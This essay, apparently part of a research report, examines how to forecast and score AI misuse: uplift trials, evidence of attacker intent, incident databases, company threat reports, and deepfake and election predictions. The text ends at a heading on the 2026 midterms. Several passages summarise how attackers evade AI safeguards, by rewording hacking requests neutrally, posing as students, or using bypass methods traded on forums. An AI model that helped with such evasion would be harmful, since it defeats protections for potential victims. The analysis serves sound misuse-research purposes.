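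In Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), 62 volunteers attempted a hacking exercise first without and then with the company's Llama 3 model, which gave them no significant advantage. Two years later, Yu and colleagues found a large advantage with a model that did not exist at the time of Meta's trial. In biology, a trial with 153 novices found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on their laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found, however, that the models had often given wrong advice of a kind that 2026 models no longer give.

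Comparing trials from different years gives only a rough idea of progress, because the participants, tasks and tools change along with the models. For instance, Meta's volunteers consulted a chatbot, while the penetration testers had a tool that could carry out much of the attack on its own.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave everyone in a pilot study the same programming task and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between two models both in use in 2026. The task was to make a program for training AI run faster, so the figure does not apply to hacking, but researchers could use the same design with a hacking exercise to measure how much each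 new model adds.

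## How can it be judged who wants to use AI for harm, and who will?

A trial can show how much a model would help an attacker, but not whether anyone wants to attack or would choose AI to do it. Nobody can observe intent directly, so analysts infer it from what people say and do, and each kind of evidence can mislead them. They can often estimate how common a wish is in a large group, but judging what one person wants is much harder. Wishes also change, and some people will want to do a harmful thing only once a new tool makes it easy.

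### Evidence of intent

Public statements are the most obvious evidence. In *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, a conference paper about nuclear programmes, Fuhrmann (2015) argues that a statement is more informative when the speaker has something to lose by making it. Every government says its reactors are peaceful, so the claim reveals little. A leader who announces a wish for nuclear weapons risks sanctions or an attack, which makes the announcement more believable, though it may still be bluster. Egypt's president Nasser promised in 1961 to get atomic weapons "at any cost" if Israel did, but he may have been playing to the Egyptian public and other Arab leaders.

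Past conduct is harder to fake, but it doesn't help in judging first offenders. Relying on it can also lead analysts to miss changes, as it did with Iraq in 2002.

Purchases often have innocent explanations. When Algeria turned out to have a reactor built with Chinese help, American officials debated whether it was for research or weapons and reached only guarded conclusions. An AI subscription is much weaker evidence of intent than a reactor, because so many people subscribe. Stolen AI accounts are slightly better evidence. Their price more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. This suggests that criminals want them more, although a shortage of accounts for sale could also have raised the price.

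Recruiting accomplices takes more commitment than talking about a crime, because any recruit might go to the police. But a criminal's advertisement for a programmer may look like any other, and an advertisement that openly seeks help with a crime may come from a swindler or an undercover officer.

Criminal forums contain a lot of talk that is easy to misread. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) analysed about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum reached through software that hides users' locations. They divided fraud into six stages, from technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Of the 50,761 accounts, 72 per cent had posted about only one stage. Only 89 had posted about all three of the later stages (forging identities, attacking banks and laundering money) and at least one earlier stage. Those 89 can't be taken as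 the number of serious criminals, because a specialist can do serious harm at a single stage. But the typical account outside the most active 9 per cent posted twice, within a day, which is weak evidence that its user is determined to commit fraud.

AI terms appeared in 0.30 per cent of the posts and comments, mostly in the hacking community. The community about banks had three mentions among 6,467 posts and comments. These low counts don't show that fraudsters rarely use AI, because people making money from a method have little reason to describe it in public. The FBI logged more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025.

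Forum talk can also be a performance. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes great excitement about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safety limits. Members begged for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using these chatbots successfully. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was little more than an unrestricted ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues think much of the talk was a way of belonging to a hacker community.

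The search method also affects what researchers find. When Hughes and colleagues used a language model to select threads about AI-assisted coding, they got longer and more interesting discussions, but a badly distorted picture of what most members were doing.

Attackers can easily disguise their requests to AI systems, even though requests seem like more direct evidence of intent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote each of their 100 hacking questions in two forms, one that revealed the attacker's purpose and a more detailed one in neutral language. The three models answered 64 to 81 per cent of the questions that revealed the purpose and 90 to 99 per cent of the neutral ones. Google has also caught attackers posing as students and researchers. Requests can be ambiguous even without disguise, since someone who asks how to wipe a disk beyond recovery may be covering up a crime or protecting their privacy.

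Harmful intentions are especially hard to detect when they are rare. If an AI company had 10 million users and 100 of them were planning an attack, a filter that flagged 90 per cent of the planners and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged users would be planning an attack.

Goldstein and Sastry recommend looking at who is misusing a system, for what exact purpose, and how often. One question from one terrorist means much less than repeated questions from dozens of groups that then show signs of acting on the answers. Analysts can also be wrong about the purpose. For example, they might expect terrorists to ask a model about chemicals, but find them using it to choose a time and place for an attack. Goldstein and Sastry call one source of such mistakes "mirroring", in which analysts assume that adversaries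 would misuse a system the same way the analysts would.

### Can anyone know another's intentions?

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged the same adversaries. She studied British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She found that leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, while agencies concentrated on military strength, which they had the staff and expertise to measure. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through meeting him, while American agencies were still stressing the size of the Soviet arsenal.

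Either habit can lead to error. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away wrongly believing that Hitler would keep his word. The agencies' habit of inferring intent from capability is a risk for anyone judging AI misuse, because model tests produce precise numbers that are easy to mistake for evidence of what people want.

To see whether governments pay attention to costly signals of intent, Fuhrmann examined which countries able to make material for nuclear bombs became targets in military disputes. It made no detectable difference whether their leaders had said they wanted the bomb, or whether the countries had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons or spent heavily on nuclear power. Countries led by former rebels were more likely to become targets, and he infers that governments judge intent partly by a leader's background. This evidence is indirect,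 because countries get into disputes for many reasons besides fear of a bomb.

Sebastian Rosato, another political scientist, is more sceptical. He argues that great powers can never be confident that others' intentions are peaceful, because intentions exist in a few people's minds, those people have reasons to hide them, and most of what states do is consistent with both good and bad intentions. Even a correct reading may soon be out of date. India, for example, concealed its preparations for a nuclear test. In July 1972 an American diplomatic telegram reported no evidence that India had decided to carry one out, but work towards it had already begun, and India exploded a device in 1974.

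Rosato makes a strong case against certainty about intentions, but a forecaster needs only a probability. American agencies could not be certain of Putin's plans in early 2022, but their warning was correct and useful. Forecasting common crimes doesn't require knowing any individual's intentions. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones, and a police analyst can do the same for fraud. The sceptics' argument matters most for forecasts about small groups and lone attackers, because there are few past cases to count.

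### Preparing for capability alone

Military planners have long dealt with this uncertainty by preparing for what an enemy can do rather than what it seems likely to do. A government can change its intentions overnight but needs years to build an army, so its forces are the safer guide. This rule would have helped Israel in October 1973, when its analysts misread a visible build-up of enemy forces. But the rule is costly to follow. Israel had spent a considerable amount raising its readiness earlier that year, and no attack came.

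The main objection is that the rule treats every possible harm as a threat. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons worried the United States less than five North Korean ones would. A ranking by capability alone would put Britain first. The problem is worse with AI because a general-purpose model can do many things. One that writes a convincing letter can help someone fake a job reference, a doctor's note, a will or a ransom demand. A defender can't decide which of these to prepare for without some idea of who wants to do what.

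AI also weakens the original reason for the rule, which was that armies change slowly while intentions can change quickly. A new model can give millions of people a new ability in a day, but the wish to steal money stays much the same from year to year. And when everyone can use the same model, having access to it doesn't help distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones.

Planning by capability still makes sense when a harm would be catastrophic and the defence takes a long time to build. A government that waited for proof of intent before stockpiling vaccines might be too late. For harms that are common and easy to cause, where defenders can respond as cases appear, evidence of intent is a better guide to where to direct effort.

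### Wanting a harm and choosing AI for it

People who want to do harm have little reason to use AI unless it is better than their other options. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that would encourage attackers to adopt it: lower costs, the ability to attack many more victims at once, less need for skill, and a better chance of getting past defences. Goldstein and Sastry add reliability. An expensive, unreliable system that writes malicious software no better than existing tools is unlikely to attract many users.

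AI's clearest advantage seems to be its low cost, but many criminals were not paying for the labour it would replace. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 METR analysis which found that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do. Hughes and colleagues drew on 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and found that beginners could already get ready-made scripts, some of them free. AI-written code offered these beginners little, and they often lacked the knowledge to find its mistakes.

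People who could already program saved time by using AI, mostly on ordinary software rather than tools specific to crime. Uptake was clearest in schemes that already depended on automation and make very little from each page or victim, such as spam websites and fake social media accounts. AI was also used in some forms of romance fraud. Another popular method was selling e-books written by a chatbot, which usually earned a few hundred dollars a week.

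AI can help attackers get past defences that detect repetition, because it can word the same message in many ways. But people who ran fake accounts still had to introduce automated content gradually, with a lot of manual effort, to avoid being banned. They also had to get around AI companies' safeguards, and from late 2024 forum members complained that methods for doing so usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse, even though they don't stop determined attackers.

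Using a commercial chatbot also risks exposure, because it leaves records with a company that can close the account or help the police. Suppose a gang would save £300 a week by having a chatbot write its messages, but would add a 1 per cent chance each week of an investigation that costs it £50,000. The expected loss is £500 a week, more than the £300 it saves, so the gang is better off writing its own messages. It could avoid this risk by running a model on its own computers, but forum members found such models slower and less capable.

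### Barriers that fell in 2026

Much of this evidence predates 2026, when AI became more attractive to attackers. Hughes and colleagues took a second sample of threads, up to July 2026, and found that forum members had begun adopting Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers from January, just as legitimate programmers had. Skill still mattered, and beginners complained that they could not get useful results. People also often announced a finished project, then complained that they could not make money from it.

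Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a more capable group of organised criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software weakness. Google's analysts had high confidence that AI had helped the criminals find and exploit the weakness, the first such case they had identified. The analysts told the software's maker about it and may have prevented the attack.

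The same report describes how APT45, a North Korean state hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive requests to an AI model to analyse known software weaknesses and check code written to exploit them. Google's analysts thought the resulting collection of attack tools would have been impractical to manage without AI. North Korea wanted to break into foreign networks long before it had these models, so AI changed how much work its hackers could do rather than their intent.

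By September, attackers needed less labour as well. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected profit-seeking attacker who compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions, and the system fixed its own problems without an operator. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) covers the same trend. In November the European Union's cybersecurity agency gave a similar warning about the scale and speed of attacks, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

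Google's researchers now say that everyone they track probably uses AI "in some capacity" (Woollacott, 2026, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*), which could mean anything from translating an email to automating a whole attack. The remark is compatible with what Hughes and colleagues found, because they studied open forums full of beginners and small-time fraudsters, whereas Google tracks states and established gangs. Hughes and colleagues also caution that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats. But the forum data stop in July, and open forums are a poor place to look for the most capable attackers.

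### How many people want it

Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. Far more want to defraud someone, as the size of Dread suggests, and the number who would humiliate an acquaintance with a fake picture may be in the millions. The same improvement in AI therefore affects these harms very differently.

Suppose 20 people want to commit mass murder and 2 million want to make a sexual fake of someone they know, and AI raises the share of each group with the ability to do so from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. The number of people able to make the fakes rises from 2,000 to 20,000. The chance that at least one of the 20 would-be murderers has the ability rises from about 2 per cent to 18 per cent. There is probably still no capable murderer, but the added risk of one could matter more than all the extra fakes because the harm would be so much worse.

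Averages are less useful for the smaller group, which has only 20 people. One patient, competent person may be more dangerous than the other 19 together, and a forecaster who overlooks ten people has missed half the group.

Lone attackers are particularly hard to count because they do not need to recruit anyone or discuss their plans. In January 2025 an explosion in a rented vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas injured seven people. Police said the attacker, an American soldier who acted alone and died at the scene, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity. The case does not show that he needed AI to carry out the attack.

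### Intent that follows capability

Estimates of how many people want to cause a harm can go out of date when a new tool makes it easier, because people will act on a much weaker wish if doing so takes ten seconds than if it takes a week. In an imaginary town of 10,000 people, two might make a sexual fake of a neighbour if it took a week to learn how, 20 if it took an evening, and 200 if they only had to press a button. A survey of intent done before the button existed would have missed most of the eventual offenders.

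Sexual fakes of real people followed roughly this course. In 2023 a forum member was selling them for $1 each, or $75 for 90, so a buyer had to find the seller and pay. In early 2026 the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let ordinary users make such images with very few restrictions. Many did, and the outcry included calls to ban X. Some of these users may have wanted such images for years, but others were opportunists who would never have gone to a criminal forum for them.

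Singer's formula can account for this only if intent can change along with capability. If a tool raises capability from 0.2 to 0.8 and intent stays at 0.1, the threat grows fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.08. If the tool also raises intent to 0.3, the threat grows twelvefold, to 0.24.

Making crime easier probably attracts fewer new criminals to the worst crimes, since effort is not the main thing that stops most people from committing murder. Where it does attract more criminals, the increase does not always last. Romance fraudsters complained to each other that victims had become more suspicious of automated messages and that some had started relationships with chatbots instead.

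Forecasters may be able to anticipate some of these changes. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for abusive images to measure how well safeguards are working. A falling price could mean that the images are becoming easier to make, and that people who would not have paid for them before may soon make their own.

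## How can a prediction of misuse be checked against what happened?

Between 2018 and 2023 four groups of experts published broad surveys of how people might misuse AI. Many of their warnings lack a date, a probability or a clearly defined event, so nobody can score them without first rewriting them. Evidence of later misuse is also incomplete, because attackers hide what they do and victims may not know that AI was involved. A fair check needs rules that make each prediction precise and account for the missing evidence.

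### Four surveys of possible misuse

For *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues drew on a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. They covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and reasoned from general features of AI. Because software can do some tasks more cheaply than people and is easy to copy, they expected more attackers to carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. They also included fictional scenarios "not intended to be definitive forecasts". On intent, they argued that attackers who can stay anonymous and never see their victims may be more willing to attack, but they did not estimate how many people wanted to.

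University College London held a similar workshop in 2019 and published a ranking of AI-enabled crimes in 2020. The 31 participants came from universities, companies, the police, defence and other parts of government. In small groups, they compared possible crimes by the harm to victims, the profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. For each criterion, they arranged the crimes on a grid with one place at either extreme and four in the middle. The organisers averaged the results, added achievability to difficulty of stopping, added harm to profit, and used the lower of the two sums as each crime's score.

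This method shows which crimes worried the participants most, but not how likely they thought any of them was. Some crime has to take the top place on the grid even if all are improbable. The participants also looked up to 15 years ahead, so a crime that has not appeared by 2026 may still do so. "Profit" included any criminal aim, such as spreading terror, so it measures motive and is not evidence that anyone was planning the crime.

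*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* followed in November 2020, from the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency, Europol. The three organisations combined their own research with ideas from a workshop. They separated present misuse from future misuse, for which there was "no evidence or literature yet". Their "present" category included demonstrations by security researchers, which show only that a misuse is possible. They also read criminal forums, which gave them some evidence of intent, and searched a large collection of malicious files for traces of common AI software.

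The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, is the closest of the four to an intelligence assessment. Officials used intelligence assessments as well as research and expert opinion, and defined a threat as a risk "involving an actor with intent". They judged, for example, that criminals were "highly likely" to adopt generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) as fast as the general population. They included the British probability yardstick, which readers can use to turn such phrases into numbers. Elsewhere they wrote only that AI "could" or "can" do something, and nobody can score those statements for accuracy.

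### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection of reports of harm and near misses involving AI. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reported that it held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since the start of 2025. These figures do not show how many times AI did harm, because one entry may cover a single event or a news story about thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 12 entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them from two entries.

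The database covers accidents and malfunctions as well as deliberate harm. Hoffmann separates "AI misuse", where only the user intends harm, from "harm by design", where the developer intends it too, as with apps made to produce sexual fakes. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a criminal misused an ordinary model or used one built for crime. Predictions about deliberate harm usually cover both categories, so a scorer should count both.

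Editors of the AI Incident Database depend on journalists, who favour surprising or controversial stories, and on people who submit a small fraction of those stories, almost all in English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that such records typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often harm occurs. Editors also have limited time, so they must choose between studying each incident in depth and recording every similar one (*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, 2022). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that doubts about the cause and extent of harm are unavoidable, even with careful editing.

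The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated this work. Its monitor takes in news from a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models pick out "incidents", in which AI contributed to harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. The OECD does not verify the articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, so a crime that leads to a long court case could be counted several times.

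Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American suicide and self-harm cases and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of almost tenfold. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Company threat reports

AI companies have evidence that journalists lack, such as what an attacker asked a model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). In some of the hacking cases, investigators followed the attackers from choosing a target to stealing its data. The report is good evidence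 that the misuse happened and, in those hacking cases, that it succeeded.

Anthropic's report of misuse cases is poor evidence of how common misuse is, because its investigators selected the "most notable and novel" activity and said the cases "aren't typical misuse". If the next report had twice as many cases, misuse might have doubled, but the investigators might equally have become better at finding it or decided to publish more.

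A company also sees only its own service. Someone Anthropic bans can switch to a rival's model or run one on their own computer, and an attacker who never used Claude will not appear in Anthropic's records. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. Those models' stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, but the report would look the same if Anthropic had missed some attackers.

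Anthropic has also studied a broader sample, the 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated checks as well as investigations, so they are a better guide to ordinary offenders than a few selected cases. The number of accounts may not match the number of offenders, however, because one person can open several, and an attacker in the September report used access stolen from a victim for about three weeks. Combining companies' reports can also lead to counting the same activity twice, because Microsoft had already described part of one of the September campaigns under another name.

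Anthropic also tries to estimate uplift, but its logs record only what the attacker did with AI, so its investigators have to judge what the attacker would have done without it.

### Police and complaint figures

Police forces and complaint centres hear from victims whom no journalist or AI company knows about. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, about 18 times the number of incidents of every kind that the AI Incident Database had gathered in five years. But a complaint is not a proven crime, and the total depends on whether victims can tell that AI was used. They may mistake a cloned voice for a human mimic, or the reverse. Many victims never complain, because they are embarrassed or expect nothing to come of it.

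Courts examine the evidence more closely, but a verdict requires the police to have caught somebody and can come years after the crime. Complaint figures are probably the best starting point for checking predictions about common fraud. Court files and detailed company reports are more useful for rare and serious attacks, because a single well-documented case can show whether the prediction was right.

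### How to make a vague prediction scorable

In their 2023 paper, British officials wrote that generative AI would almost certainly continue to "lower the barriers to entry for less sophisticated threat actors" who wanted to carry out attacks previously beyond them. People could argue for years about whether this came true, even though it sounds definite and includes a probability. To judge the prediction, a scorer has to settle five things.

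| What to settle | Problem with the original | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Nobody has a unit for "barriers" | Someone with no training or paid experience in computing breaks into organisations' systems |
| Date | The period "to 2025" has no exact end | The break-ins happen between November 2023 and the end of 2025 |
| Threshold of harm | None | At least ten organisations lose data or money |
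| Evidence that AI made a difference | None | Logs, seized devices or testimony indicate that the attacker could not have done it without AI |
| What counts as a miss | Unclear | No such case comes to light by the end of 2026 |

The prediction then becomes: "There is at least a 95 per cent chance that, between November 2023 and the end of 2025, someone with no background in computing will use AI to break into at least ten organisations and cause each a loss, in a way that person could not have managed without AI."

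For predictions about how often something happens, Mengesha and colleagues suggest a question with four blanks for the group, its exposure, the harmful event and the period. An example is "Among British companies that receive fraudulent calls, how many lose money to a cloned voice each year?" To fill in the blanks, the scorer must decide whether the prediction is about all companies or only those that criminals tried to defraud.

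The deadline is ambiguous because the officials referred both to "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025, and to things happening "by 2025", which could mean by the start or the end of that year. An attack in June 2025 would be in time only if the deadline was the end of 2025. Using that deadline gives the forecaster the benefit of the doubt.

Rules that require companies to report incidents vary widely in their thresholds of harm. Among those compared in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), one Californian threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, while European rules for financial firms include a threshold of €100,000. A break-in that harmed 10,000 users might not meet the Californian threshold. Gomez and colleagues also tested their own criteria on ten cases and found that judging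 each event separately can hide harm that builds up from thousands of small ones. For common crimes, the threshold should therefore apply to the total harm over the whole period.

In increasing order of strength, evidence about AI's role can show that the attacker used AI, that AI did an important part of the work, or that the attack would have failed or been much smaller without it. The first is enough to confirm a prediction that criminals will "use" AI, but a prediction that AI will "enable" an attack requires the third. Showing the third usually involves some inference, because nobody can rerun a crime without AI. An uplift trial can support that inference by showing that people with the attacker's skills seldom succeed at the same task without AI.

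A waiting period after the deadline gives investigators time to find and publish cases. Anthropic's September report, for instance, appeared nine months after the earliest activity it covers. If the evidence is still too poor to decide, the scorer can leave the prediction unresolved and calculate the score for both outcomes.

Small changes in these definitions can decide whether a prediction scores well or badly. If "almost certain" means 97.5 per cent, the squared error is about 0.001 if a qualifying case turns up and 0.95 if none does. Scoring both a strict and a lenient version of the prediction is therefore useful. The lenient version might require only one victim and count cases where AI did an important part of the work. If the strict version fails, the officials were not necessarily wrong, since they never agreed to that wording.

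Scoring every dated claim in a document prevents critics from judging it by its wildest scenario and admirers from judging it by its safest remark. The scorer should also search the incident records for serious harms that nobody predicted, because checking only the predictions would miss them.

### Attacks that stay secret

If a predicted attack happens but is never reported, the record will wrongly show a miss. This is more likely when the attack is easy to hide. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack has taken place, and no report of one appears. If 80 per cent of such attacks are reported, the chance that one happened falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50), or about 17 per cent. If 20 per cent are reported, it falls only to about 44 per cent.

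An attack that kills thousands of people is almost impossible to hide, although AI's part in it might stay hidden. Spies try to leave no trace, and a company that has paid a blackmailer may prefer to keep quiet. A lack of reports is therefore strong evidence that mass killings have not happened, but weak evidence that espionage or blackmail has not.

Failed attacks are even easier to miss than successful ones. Mengesha and colleagues observe that "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". The missing failures make attackers look more successful than they are. If criminals make 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed, the true success rate is 2 per cent. If the record contains 15 of the successes but only 30 of the failures, the rate appears to be 33 per cent.

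### Rising reports and missing denominators

The number of recorded incidents can rise because people report a larger share of them, because more people use AI, or because each use does more harm. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 AI-assisted frauds a year and victims report 5 per cent of them, or 50. If publicity raises that share to 15 per cent, reports triple to 150 even though the number of frauds stays the same.

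Researchers working on the OECD's monitor found that reported incidents had risen in number but stayed fairly stable as a share of all AI-related news events. Much of the rise may therefore reflect growth in AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. Using shares corrects for growing interest in AI generally, but not for a sudden surge of media interest in one theme, such as cyberattacks.

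An incident record that always misses nine cases in ten still shows the right trend, but comparisons over time fail if the share it misses changes. That may have happened in November 2024, when the OECD replaced its method of finding incidents. The OECD has been reclassifying older incidents to make them comparable with newer ones.

Even an accurate total can be misleading without a denominator, the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in 2.4 million American conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful responses fell from 60 to 33 per cent even as their number grew. The figures concern unintended harm rather than misuse, and they are rough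 because the researchers applied OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to all chatbots.

Denominators for misuse are harder to find because criminals do not publish how many people they target. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams because the data were too poor. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by comparing it with a broad population instead of the people fraudsters had targeted.

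To check a forecast that criminals will steal £10 million with cloned voices in a year, a scorer needs only the total stolen. But the claim that cloned voices make fraud more successful is about a rate, so the scorer needs to know how many calls fraudsters made with and without cloned voices.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Brundage and colleagues described attacks they thought likely "if adequate defenses are not developed". If those attacks don't happen, it is hard to tell whether the warning succeeded or was a false alarm. The 2008 commission's forecast of an attack unless the world acted decisively has the same problem.

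Forecasters can avoid this by naming the defence and giving two probabilities, one with it in place and one without. For example, they might put the chance of a large voice-cloning fraud at a bank at 20 per cent if the bank accepts instructions by telephone, and at 4 per cent if it always calls the customer back. The scorer then uses the figure that applies to each bank.

When only some targets adopt a defence, comparing them with the rest can help check a forecast. Suppose 50 banks introduce the call-back and 50 do not, and large frauds hit two banks in the first group and ten in the second. Those results match the forecast and suggest that the defence worked, but they don't prove it, because banks that call customers back may also be more careful in other ways.

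If only one forecast exists and everyone adopts the defence, the scorer has to look for traces of the attacks that the defence stopped, such as failed calls, arrests or closed accounts. Closing an account does not always prevent a crime. Anthropic disrupted every operation in its September report, but some attackers had already stolen large amounts of data, and others may have switched to a different model.

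## Which predictions about AI fakes came true?

Propagandists, fraudsters, and teenagers who want sexual pictures of classmates can all use software that imitates faces, voices or writing styles. Experts worried most about propagandists. Political fakes appeared, but they became common later than many people feared, and nobody has shown that they changed the result of a national election. Fraudsters adopted cloned voices and faces much as predicted, although victims link AI to only about 4 per cent of the losses they report to the FBI. Sexual fakes came first, but two of the best-known early surveys of AI misuse did not list them. All three groups could get much the same tools, so comparing them gives some idea of how much forecasters gain by considering intent as well as capability.

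### Early warnings about fake news

In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed uses of AI that they thought plausible within five years. These included highly realistic videos of national leaders making inflammatory remarks they had never made, and automated disinformation that addressed individual voters in swing districts. The list gave no probabilities, so a scorer can only mark each prediction as a hit or a miss.

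The prediction about fake videos partly came true. In March 2022, before the deadline, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude and Zelensky exposed it the same day, so the prediction apparently failed if such a video had to fool a large audience, though it came true if somebody only had to circulate one. By February 2023, there was also no well-documented case of AI-written messages tailored to individual swing voters, but private messages are easy to hide, so this is weaker evidence that the prediction failed.

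Brundage and colleagues also thought that good forgeries would help people deny genuine evidence. Donald Trump tried this in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024) found that falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it.

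In the summer of 2018, some researchers made a bet that was much more specific than most of the professional forecasts, and so easier to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Bet on First Deepfakes Political Scandal* describes the wager, made for cocktails, on whether a fake video of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it, with a deadline at the end of the year. No such video appeared, so the sceptics won.

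In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and fill social media with abuse. It released the full model that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The warning had no deadline, so it could not be proved wrong, and people did later use better models in these ways. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 AI-written sites in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. Many of them exist to earn money from advertising rather than to influence votes. OpenAI was right about what the technology could do, but it did not say who would want to use it that way.

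### The 2024 elections

Forecasts for 2024 were more urgent because about half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections that year. For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, published that January, the World Economic Forum asked experts to choose up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis during the year. AI-generated misinformation came second, after extreme weather, and 53 per cent of the experts chose it. That figure is a share of experts, not a probability, so it has no Brier score.

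American intelligence agencies were more restrained. In September 2024 ODNI described AI as a "malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". It noted that foreign governments still had to get around the restrictions in AI tools, avoid detection and get their material to the right audience. ODNI assessed obstacles as well as capability, and its judgement has held up well.

Some people did try to deceive voters with AI fakes. Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in a fake version of President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. A political consultant had arranged the calls. Biden won the primary easily, even though his name was not on the ballot and supporters had to write it in.

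Researchers who looked for such fakes found fewer than the forecasts implied. Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or fakes during the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that these changed the results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, such as those in which candidates used AI to translate their own speeches. They also argued that propagandists could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

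Romania is the hardest case for the claim that nothing happened. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner. This was a crisis, but the evidence mainly concerned networks of accounts and undisclosed payments, not AI fakes, so the case does not count under a rule that AI must have played an important part.

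The warnings may have prevented some misuse. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Successful prevention should produce refusals like these, but most of the requests were probably jokes, and a determined propagandist could have used a model without such limits. The experts' forecast of a global crisis still counts as wrong, because they could have accounted for safeguards that companies had already announced.

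### The 2026 midterms

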